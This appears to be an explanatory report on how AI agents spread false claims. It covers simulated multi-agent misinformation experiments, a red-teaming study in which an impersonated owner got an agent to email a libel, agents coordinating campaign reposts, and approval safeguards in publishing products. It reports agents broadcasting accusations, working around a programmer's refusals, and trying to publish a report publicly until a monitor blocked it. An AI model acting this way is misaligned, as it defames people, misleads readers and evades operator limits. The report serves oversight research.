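The researchers also compared three network shapes: one in which every agent was connected to every other, a branching tree, and two separate communities with a link between them. For most models, the shape hardly affected how many agents eventually accepted a claim, but it did affect how quickly they accepted it. Among the Qwen models, the last agent to accept a claim took an average of 3.7 rounds in the two-community network and 5.1 in the fully connected one. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which delays them. This measure excludes agents that accepted a claim in the first round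 and never changed their minds.

The researchers also silenced the fabricator halfway through, and five rounds later acceptance of its claims had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, for both models tested. But its articles stayed online and the honest agents kept their notes, so they still had most of what had convinced them. Similarly, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apologised without removing its post. A more informative test would also delete the articles, which operators can often do with their own agents' posts.

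### When no agent means to deceive

Most of the documented incidents involved no instruction to lie, so an experiment without a deliberately deceptive agent is a closer match. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents discuss questions of common sense, fact and moral judgement. One or more of them had first read a short false passage that pointed to a wrong answer, with no hint that it might be unreliable. The agents ran on three open models, Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. They settled each question by a vote or by "consensus", which here meant the last speaker's final answer.

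For comparison, the researchers gave the same passages to the same number of agents, but had all three answer separately and took the majority answer. If agents do better in discussion than in this vote, they have corrected a mistake, but if they only do as well, the mistake may just have been outvoted.

A false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points when it was relevant to the question, and usually by no more than 6 when it wasn't. Rewriting the passage as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference.

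When one of the three agents had read the passage, discussion was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions, discussion was 7 to 12 points worse under voting, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded an agent that would otherwise have helped outvote it. The misinformed agent disagreed more often than the others did but wasn't unusually persuasive. It changed other agents' answers most often when it spoke last. Agents that disagreed with it then adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first.

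Discussion helped when at least two of the three agents had read the passage. For GLM and GPT-OSS, it beat the silent vote by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus, while Llama benefited on only some of the questions. Even with discussion, a group in which every agent had read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing.

A second agent is a weak check on the first. In groups of five, at most 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one, so the informed agents prevailed mostly by outnumbering the misinformed ones.

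These figures are probably close to the worst case for such passages. The discussions used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed were misleading, and the passages they did not confirm did three to seven times less damage on the common-sense and moral questions. The judges were two of the three models being tested. Since the agents spoke in the same order every turn, the advantage of speaking last may not carry over to a group chat where anyone can reply at any time.

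### Warnings before and corrections after

Yu and colleagues tested two ways to prevent false beliefs and two ways to correct them, all on Qwen3-8B agents. The prevention methods ran from the start, and the correction methods began in round 6, after the fabricator had stopped.

| Defence | Claims accepted at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Prevention: label the original background pages "official source" | 83.4% |
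| Prevention: remind agents to judge independently and assess information before relying on it | 79.7% |
| Correction: add one article refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Correction: send every agent a notice that the claim is false | 27.8% |

The experiments are weak evidence that correction works better than prevention, because the corrections named the false claim while the preventive measures were general advice. The "official" labels were on pages that didn't mention the invented thing, so an agent had nothing to weigh against the fabricator's article. Nobody tested the obvious preventive measure, checking the article before it goes online.

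The refutation did well given that, by the time it appeared, the fabricator had published five articles and the honest agents could have added 25 more. The notice worked better, probably because it reached every agent directly instead of having to appear in a search. But it gave no evidence beyond a reference to a "review". Agents that believe a true notice without evidence may well believe a false one too, but the experiment didn't test this.

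Becker and colleagues had more success with a general warning, a single sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When the passage was true, it did not measurably lower accuracy under voting. The result may differ from Yu's because the questions were different. An agent that distrusts a passage about common sense can rely on what it already knows, but it knows nothing about the Rowan fitness band, so its only safe answer is "uncertain".

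Becker and colleagues also tried adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never made the group more accurate, and on moral questions it made two of the models worse. The researchers think the agent spoke too late, after the others had stated their answers.

### Thirty rewrites of a news story

Agents can also distort a claim gradually as they pass it on. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) sent news articles through chains of 30 agents, each of which rewrote the previous agent's version. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt that gave it one of 21 personas, such as a young parent, a medical expert or a conservative religious leader. The study used ten short articles on seven topics, though it describes them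 as ten subject areas.

An automated auditor, also a language model, wrote ten factual questions about each original article. After every rewrite it counted how many of the answers a reader could no longer recover. The average of this count over the chain decided how the researchers classified the result:

- up to 1 fact lost: "factual error"
- more than 1 and up to 3: "lie"
- more than 3: "propaganda"

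When every agent in a chain had the same persona, 66 of 210 chains reached "propaganda". With randomly mixed personas, 179 of 210 chains (85%) did. Among the single-persona chains, those with the young parent persona lost the most facts, 5.5 on average, while those with neutral news agencies, investigative journalists or medical experts lost fewer than two. In the worst single-persona chains, most of the damage came between about the fifth and ninth rewrites.

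The labels overstate what the auditor measures. An accurate summary that left out four of the ten facts would score 4, which counts as propaganda. An agent that kept all ten facts and added an invented endorsement would score 0, so the auditor could have missed the worst claims in the AI Village emails. "Lie" and "propaganda" also imply intent, which the study didn't measure.

The scores also depend on the auditor being right, and Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a "perfect" one. If the auditor misses an answer because the wording has changed, it records a loss that didn't happen. This error is more likely after 30 rewrites than after one.

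The experiment shows that repeated rewriting loses detail quickly, and that instructions about tone and role affect how much is lost. The conclusions about topics are weaker. One education article was among the most distorted in the single-persona chains and another was the least distorted of all, so the particular article may matter more than its subject. People on social media can also repost a story without rewriting it, which preserves every fact.

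### A libel sent from a real email account

The next experiment, reported in *Agents of Chaos*, used real accounts. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun, and used Claude Opus or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

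In the libel test, shortly after those two weeks, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi. She told Ash that someone named "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to warn all its email contacts and get other agents to write about it on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

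The name means "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so many people would have recognised the accusation as invented. Within minutes, several recipients wrote to the researcher to ask about the message. Shapira and colleagues don't report that any other agent repeated the claim, so this is evidence only that one agent will broadcast a libel.

Other cases in the study come closer to spontaneous spread. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored on a page that the researcher could edit, and Ash shared the link with another agent without being asked. In another case, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's request to move a file was part of a manipulation attempt. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future, though the researchers found no lasting record of this in its memory. Doug's warning was sensible, but an agent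 could spread a false accusation about a person in the same way.

The agents didn't always comply. One refused to post a fake system announcement on Moltbook after decoding the hidden instructions in it, and kept refusing as the researcher tried other approaches. Ash may have behaved differently because the impersonation made it think the order came from its owner. The experiments don't show how often either outcome would occur, because the researchers were looking for examples of failure, not estimating rates.

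### Ten agents with a campaign to run

Ash had detailed orders to spread its message. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California, tested what agents do when they have a goal but no instructions on how to cooperate. It simulated a network like X with 50 agents. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Of the other 40, whose profiles were based on real Twitter users, half were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it.

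The ten agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal; in the second, they also knew who their teammates were; and in the third, they also held regular strategy sessions.

| | Goal only | Teammates named | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
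| Average cascade size | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The agents reposted each other and copied each other's wording without being told to. One explained that it was repeating a message similar to one that had already attracted engagement. Another reposted a message because several teammates had already done so, and to give it "a wider audience".

The researchers emphasise that naming the teammates worked almost as well as holding meetings. But even before the agents knew who was on their side, teammates received 82% of the reposts (first column), although they made up only 9 of the 49 other accounts, or 18%. Much of the apparent coordination may come from ten agents looking for posts with the same hashtag.

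The study measured the spread of a hashtag, not of a false claim, and the researchers note that using the hashtag doesn't necessarily mean supporting the campaign. They ran each condition only three times, too few to test the difference in hashtag use reliably. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. The finding relevant to accidental errors is that agents treat a colleague's repost as a reason to repost, a reason unrelated to whether the post is true.

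### What researchers have counted on Moltbook

Several groups have collected very large samples from Moltbook, where agents can be observed outside the laboratory, but they have mostly counted harmful posts rather than false ones. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorted malicious activity on the network into 74 classes and profiled two spam campaigns. Another study, summarised in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), classed 27% of posts as harmful. We can infer little about accuracy from either result, because harmful posts such as insults needn't contain a factual claim, and a polite post about a new software tool can be entirely wrong.

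Measuring false claims would mean checking posts one statement at a time. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) split agents' answers to quiz questions into 85,022 claims and found that 6.5% were false and another 2.6% were impossible to verify. The unverifiable share would probably be much larger on Moltbook, where an agent may write about its owner or its own experiences.

It's also unclear who wrote the posts. If the estimate that Shambaugh cited is right, people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity, and most of the network's content is poor evidence about agents. Complex describes a preprint by Ning Li that examined six viral episodes on Moltbook and traced none of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement. The article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) calls even the bot-written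 posts "more puppetry than autonomy", since people set up the accounts and write the prompts. Fortune (2026) reports that security researchers found they could change live posts on the site, so the text of a post may not be the original.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 accounts and found that 89% of comments were shallow and only 4% of interactions were reciprocal. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) similarly concluded from 1.3 million posts over 40 days that the "social layer largely fails to emerge". However, *Agents in the Wild* also found that adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones.

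### Simulated readers and real ones

The Moltbook results suggest that the simulations overstate how closely agents read one another. In Yu's experiment, every honest agent had to search for the claim and give a verdict on it in every round. On Moltbook, most accounts seem to post without paying much attention to others, and an agent in ordinary use may never come across the claim. The 84% acceptance rate among agents that examine a claim ten times therefore does not predict how many agents would believe it.

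The evidence is weaker still for human readers, because none of the five experiments measured what people believed or shared. Maurya and colleagues prompted a model to write like a young parent, but they didn't compare its rewrites with those of actual parents, and they warn that such results need checking against human data. The profiles in Orlando's study came from real Twitter users, but those users might not have reposted the hashtag. We can't determine the reproduction number of a false claim among people from any of these simulations.

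They are much better evidence about agents, because a simulated agent and a deployed one can run on the same model. If GPT-5.5 accepts an invented fitness band after finding three articles that share one origin, an operator who uses GPT-5.5 to write product reviews has good reason to expect the same mistake. The comparisons between conditions are also more trustworthy than the absolute figures. A one-sentence warning is easy to add, and an operator can test it on its own agent before relying on Becker's results.

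## Which products let agents publish

Most of the agents in these experiments wrote only for each other. By late 2026, many ordinary ChatGPT users could have an agent write to real people. OpenAI usually has the agent get the user's approval before it sends anything, but users can often turn this off. WordPress.com also requires approval. Software that people run themselves may never require it, and Grok, the chatbot on X, posts public replies that no one reads first.

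### ChatGPT

A ChatGPT user can connect outside accounts, such as Outlook or Slack, and choose how much ChatGPT may do in them without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets some changes through, while riskier ones may need approval or be refused.
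- "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts.

OpenAI says that sending an email, message or comment may need extra review. It offers "Allow all actions" only for some individual apps and connections, not for a whole account. The approval prompt sometimes has an "Always allow" button, but not in employer-managed accounts or for actions that need an additional safety review. The guide doesn't make clear which emails need that review.

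An approval prompt also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the message. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a reporter describes clicking "Details" to see the exact email, then "Allow" to send it. A user could presumably click "Allow" without opening "Details".

Companies can build their own "workspace agents", which run on a schedule, answer colleagues in Slack or start when another program calls them. By default, these agents need approval to make changes in other apps, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder can choose "Never ask" for some apps. The person who removes the approval step may not be the one who later runs the agent. Builders can also limit what an agent does, for example by letting it email only addresses at the company's own domain. That limit would have stopped nearly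 all the emails from the AI Village, whether or not their claims were true.

In August 2026 OpenAI added a plugin that sends texts through Apple's Messages app. By default the user approves each message and its recipients, but iClarified (2026) notes that they can choose "Always allow sending to this chat". OpenAI warns that this removes the final review. According to PhoneArena's *AI can now read your iMessages and reply on your behalf*, OpenAI also acknowledged that certain tasks could send messages without the user's approval, and released the plugin without fixing this first.

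ChatGPT also has a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers, so it can publish through website forms. By default it asks before using a site, though users can change this, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Permission to use a site doesn't mean the user has approved what ChatGPT submits there. For browser tasks in the desktop app, ChatGPT separately asks for confirmation before sending messages on a user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It's less clear whether a review or an anonymous tip counts as a message.

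The newest of these products are "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working while the user's laptop is closed. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes a dot that sorted incoming email and Slack requests and found a clash between a new flight and a meeting request Shipper hadn't read. Shipper also had frequent problems with permissions and dropped messages, and considered the version tested too buggy to recommend. OpenAI has a help page on when a dot needs approval, so at least some actions evidently require it.

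### Other ways to publish

The TechRadar reporter also asked Google's Gemini to send an email, and it replied that it couldn't send messages directly. If so, it was a draft-only product, at least in mid-2026. But a chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, and Google may offer sending elsewhere.

Anthropic's Claude models can publish through other companies' services. On 20 March 2026 WordPress.com, which hosts blogs and websites, began letting agents such as Claude and ChatGPT write to its customers' sites. Agents had been able to read those sites, but not change them, since October 2025. They connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other software. PPC Land's *WordPress.com write capabilities let AI agents edit your live site* (2026) lists 19 new operations, covering posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media.

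WordPress.com requires a person to approve every change. New posts start as drafts, and CMSWire's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write, Manage Content* reports that deleted items stay in the trash for 30 days and that the site logs every change. These measures protect the site's owner well but do less for readers, because an owner can approve a well-written post without checking its claims. An agent can also approve, answer or remove readers' comments, so a site's own agent may help decide which claims by other people's agents appear there.

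OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun, lets the operator choose the model and connect any accounts. The agents in the documented cases had email, chat and a blog, and published without anyone reading the text first. A vendor such as OpenAI can withhold the "Always allow" option for a risky action, but nobody can enforce that rule on software the operator controls.

The same applies to programs that businesses build on Claude, because the operator's own software carries out the model's requests.

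| Product | What it can publish | Approval by default? | Can the user turn it off? | Label for readers? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected apps | Email, messages, comments | Default not stated, but it asked in TechRadar's test | For some apps and connections | OpenAI's guide mentions none | Guide undated, test by June 2026 |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Email, posts and edits in connected apps | Yes | For some apps, by the builder | OpenAI's guide mentions none, but agents in Slack have their own name | Guide undated |
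| ChatGPT, Apple Messages | Text messages | Yes | Yes, for each chat | Unclear | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Text in website forms | Yes, for using a site | Yes, for using a site | A signature that websites can check | August 2026 |
| Dots | Text in apps such as Slack | For some actions | Unclear | Unclear | September 2026 |
| Gemini chatbot | Only drafts, by its own account | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | June 2026 |
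| Claude in an operator's software | Whatever the operator's tools allow | Operator decides | Operator decides | Operator decides | Undated |
| WordPress.com | Posts, pages, comments | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, but the site's log records changes | March 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Whatever the operator connects | Not in the documented cases | Operator decides | Operator decides | February 2026 |
| Grok on X | Public replies | No | There is no approval step | Replies come from Grok's own account | October 2026 |

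The table is incomplete. It leaves out Microsoft's agents and Anthropic's own apps, and lists like this go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents in detail, including ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn and replaced with ChatGPT Work.

The column on labels is the weakest, which fits the finding by Staufer and colleagues that most of the 30 products don't disclose by default that they are AI. ChatGPT's cloud browser attaches a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website. The website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A police department could use the signature to mark a tip as machine-written before a detective reads it. But someone reading a product review would see no sign of this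 unless the website displayed a notice.

Email can be even less transparent. ChatGPT can send plain-text messages from shared Outlook mailboxes if it has the right permissions, according to OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT*. If a charity connects its press office's mailbox and ChatGPT uses it to send a journalist a false figure, the journalist has good reason to treat the figure as official.

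### Why vendors loosen approval, and why they keep it

An approval step makes an always-on agent less useful, because customers buy one to stop doing the work and have to return to it for each approval. If an agent is scheduled to run at three in the morning, its emails may wait for approval until someone wakes up. OpenAI suggests using workspace agents to "qualify and engage inbound leads", which means sorting and answering enquiries from possible customers. A firm with hundreds of enquiries a day saves much less labour if an employee has to read every answer.

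Vendors are fairly open about loosening limits on agents to make them more useful. PPC Land reports that WordPress.com let agents write to sites because its users kept asking for agents that could act on a site's data as well as read it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said it expected to keep adjusting how closely users had to supervise the agent, to make it more useful while keeping it safe, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*. Competition probably also pushes vendors to require less supervision, since a customer who finds one agent's questions tiresome can switch to another.

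OpenAI's reasons for keeping approval are mostly about protecting the customer, and they don't include the risk that a message might be false. It recommends extra review for actions that can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. It also warns that websites may trick an agent into leaking data.

This makes commercial sense, because the person who suffers from a false message is often not a customer. It also affects the design of the safeguards. A rule that an agent may email only one company's staff limits who receives a false claim, but doesn't stop the agent from making one. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* does tell users to check the result and its sources before relying on it. But this is the last step in the instructions, and if the task was to submit a form, the agent may already have submitted it.

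### Grok's public replies

Grok posts replies on X with no approval step. When a user asks "@grok is this true?" under a post, the answer usually appears within seconds, too fast for anyone to review it first. The user who asked sees it at the same time as everyone else.

*Fact-check?* (2026), a paper on how social media users ask for verification, cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day. If 5% of the answers contained a false claim, a rate chosen only for illustration, the two would publish over 300 false answers a day. Some requests aren't sincere, since users also tag the chatbots to mock whoever wrote the post.

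The best figure for accuracy comes from a much smaller sample. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts that users had asked about. Grok-3, the version tested, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

Grok disagreed with the professionals 42% of the time, but it wasn't necessarily wrong each time. The professionals disagreed with one another almost as often, so many of Grok's disagreements may be over posts that are hard to classify. With 188 posts, the gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance. But the result doesn't show that Grok is as reliable as a professional, because an agreement rate counts minor and serious disagreements equally. Two fact-checkers might disagree over whether an exaggeration counts as false, while Grok might make the much worse mistake of giving the wrong date for a video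 that both of them identified correctly.

Breaking news is probably harder for Grok to assess accurately than the average post, because users ask before anyone has established the facts. Grok's record in the Middle East conflict of 2025 was mixed, and some of its accurate answers relied on professional fact-checks, which aren't yet available in the first hour of an attack.

Grok may still do some good, because its answer may be the only check readers see on many doubtful posts. Another study covered in *Fact-check?* analysed 169,137 exchanges with the chatbot and found little overlap between the posts users asked about and those with Community Notes, X's crowdsourced corrections. If Grok is wrong about a post without a note, there is nothing beside its answer to correct it.

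The same study found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, which limits both their harm and their benefit. Users who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic, so when the two chatbots disagree about a post, Republicans and Democrats may get different answers.

Grok has one advantage over the agents in the earlier incidents, which is that readers know its account is a chatbot and can see the question it is answering. Readers of an AI-written news article may have neither clue.

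### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. His email included loaded questions and the full title of the unwritten article, and he offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston at The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies.

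Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. Acutus had published 94 articles since its launch on 29 December 2025 without naming any writers or editors. The AI-text detector Pangram classed 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's own code was stronger evidence, since detectors make mistakes. It contained a "Generate Story Draft" button, a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" could ask, and a place where interviews "submitted by the agent" would appear.

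At least one person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, seems to have answered such a request without realising it. He wrote on LinkedIn about sharing his thoughts with Acutus, which he called "a production of a number of independent journalists". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes another email from Chen, sent in February, asking the campaign group to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

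The emails could do harm before any article appeared. One Acutus story criticised John Sherman, an AI-safety advocate and former broadcast journalist, for remarks about people burning down data centres. The story named the clients of his unrelated video business and reported that Acutus had contacted each of them to ask whether they would keep working with him. If it did, an agent may have put Sherman's income at risk by sending those questions.

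The site described in Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* seems to have had an approval step. Its records, which anyone could open in a browser, show an AI reviewer flagging problems in each article and someone, presumably a person, marking them as resolved. The median time from the first resolved problem to the last was 44 seconds, and the click to publish came a median of 10 seconds later. Tom's Hardware instead describes a "fully automated pipeline". It also describes "fake bylines", but Johnston found no bylines.

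Someone may have read the articles carefully before this began, but the records don't show it. The AI reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was "needs_revision", and Acutus published them anyway. The reviewer also scored house style, so those 42 weren't necessarily false. Johnston, who investigated how the site produced its articles, doesn't estimate how many contained false claims. A commenter on his post says Acutus published falsehoods about PauseAI and never corrected them when told.

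Johnston's claims about who paid for the site are less certain. He connects it to OpenAI in three steps:

1. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of the only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. The site also quoted Hynes in an article, and its coverage often suited Novus's clients.
2. One of the clients Novus lists is Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm.
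3. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The link to Novus is plausible but circumstantial. The other evidence shows that the organisations know each other, but not that any money went from Leading the Future to Acutus. Futurism fairly calls the evidence "not a smoking gun". About 15% of the articles covered AI, and many of the others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms or Republican candidates. That mix looks more like the work of a public relations firm with many clients than of one AI company.

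Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). OpenAI has also said that no outside political group speaks for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objects that this statement left out the role of OpenAI's political chief, Chris Lehane, in setting up Leading the Future. Neither Johnston nor Plagiarism Today reports a reply from Hynes or Novus. As of August, the site was still online but had published nothing since the investigation.

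Acutus attracted few human readers, but it seems to have been trying to reach other publishers and AI systems as well. It offered publishers its articles free as a wire service. It also invited AI companies' crawlers, which collect webpages, and supplied a file for language models that promised a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". A chatbot can draw its answer from a page with hardly any visitors, as happened with the invented hot-dog contest, though Johnston doesn't report that any chatbot repeated an Acutus story.

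Plagiarism Today considers the site a clumsy experiment and expects AI-made images and videos on social media to be more persuasive. They may be, but sites like this are cheap to run, and NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites rose from 277 in June 2023 to more than 3,700 by the summer of 2026.

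## Human approval before publication

At Acutus, someone apparently clicked to publish each article, typically about ten seconds after marking the last flagged problem as resolved, which is too little time to check an article. Whether an approval step stops a false claim depends on which messages it holds for review, what the reviewer can see, and how many messages the reviewer has already read that day.

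### Five ways to hold a message

The table shows five designs applied to the agent in the earlier illustration, which writes 200 messages a day, 10 of them false. A reviewer is assumed to spend three minutes on each message, which is enough time to read the text and open a source.

| Design | Reviewer's time per day | What it catches best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | 10 hours | Any error the reviewer can recognise | Errors the reviewer is too tired or too poorly informed to notice |
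| Approve a random 10% | 1 hour | Errors repeated across many messages | Most one-off errors |
| Approve only new recipients and risky topics (say 40 messages) | 2 hours | Cold emails, accusations, medical claims | A wrong price sent to a regular customer |
| Delay each message so that a person can cancel it | Depends who is watching | Errors someone happens to see in time | Anything sent overnight |
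| Draft-only access | Up to 10 hours | The same errors as approving every message | The same errors as approving every message |

If 10 of 200 messages are false, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of them, but on average nine of the ten go out unread. Sampling is therefore better for learning what an agent tends to get wrong than for stopping a particular message.

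A rule that holds messages to new recipients for human approval is easy to enforce, because software only has to compare each address with a list of known addresses. It would have held nearly all of the AI Village's emails to charities and the one to Rob Pike. Recognising a risky topic is harder, but a rule that held any post criticising a named person should have caught the post attacking Scott Shambaugh.

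Unlike a delay, an approval requirement stops a message from going out if nobody responds. The false homicide tip went out from Anthropic's test at 11:27 on a Saturday night, when a ten-minute delay would probably have made no difference.

Hospitals provide the best evidence on draft-only access, because many now use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. In hospital trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians edited nearly every draft they sent, and the time savings were inconsistent. Staff in these studies were clearly not approving drafts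 automatically, but they didn't save much work either. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of 146,000 conversations, which found that mistakes in drafts can slow doctors down. The drafts often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

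*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares existing approval steps and finds that some let the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it. Editing is especially useful for false claims, because a reviewer who doubts one sentence can delete it and publish the rest.

### Instructions and permissions

An operator can tell an agent not to contact strangers, or can give it no means of doing so. An instruction works only if the agent understands it as intended and follows it. The AI Village's agents stopped emailing strangers when told to, but promptly began making unrequested contributions on GitHub. In a similar case, a programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on using another approach, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

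Removing a permission works even if the agent doesn't cooperate, but it blocks only the route that the operator thought of. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate model that screens the agent's actions blocked the attempt. Removing only the agent's email tool would not have stopped it. Blocking all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses is much harder to get around, but it also cuts the agent off from most of the web.

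An approval step can be an instruction to the agent or a restriction built into the tool. Sage's "request outreach approval" tool is closer to an instruction, because an agent that never uses it can still send the email. If the sending tool itself requires a person to click before the email goes out, the agent can't skip approval unless it finds another way to send.

### Authorising a message and checking a claim

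A reviewer who sees only "Send this email?" and an address can confirm the recipient. A reviewer who sees the full text can also spot an obvious absurdity, as in the Philadelphia tip, but would still need the charity's letter to check Heifer's supposed endorsement.

Many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so the user could not make an informed decision.

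One remedy is to show each claim beside its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Participants judged AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, and the researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group received the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third a language model's explanation of the answer.

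With the paragraphs, people judged about as accurately as with the full article, and in less time. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them were less likely to notice errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify the answer it was given, right or wrong. An agent asked to explain its own email to a reviewer is in much the same position, so the test is fairer than it may seem.

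A link helps less than a paragraph because people seldom open it. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references more than any other system's users, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Even among 30 peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly. Unopened links can also do harm, because sources beside an answer make people more confident in it, according to research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). People who did check the sources were better at judging when to rely on the answer.

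Better displays of an agent's work may also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In the first, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

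### Publication authority

Even a careful approval is worthless if the text changes afterwards. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, a proposal from September, address this with what they call "Publication Authority", a permission to publish one exact version of a text, once. Software computes a digital fingerprint of the version under review, and a change to its claims produces a different fingerprint, so the old approval no longer applies. The version must then pass six checks:

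1. Every claim links to the evidence that the publisher's policy requires.
2. The record identifies any analysis behind the claim and its results.
3. It states whether each required measurement took place.
4. An authorised person approved this exact version.
5. The page that readers see matches the approved version.
6. Later challenges, corrections and withdrawals will stay attached to the record.

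Each check ends in "pass", "fail" or "cannot verify", and a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another. The software issues a permit to publish only if all six checks pass, and each permit can be used only once. A failed check must identify the specific fault. The proposal calls the resulting records "falsifiable" because an outsider can reconstruct the basis for publication and contest it.

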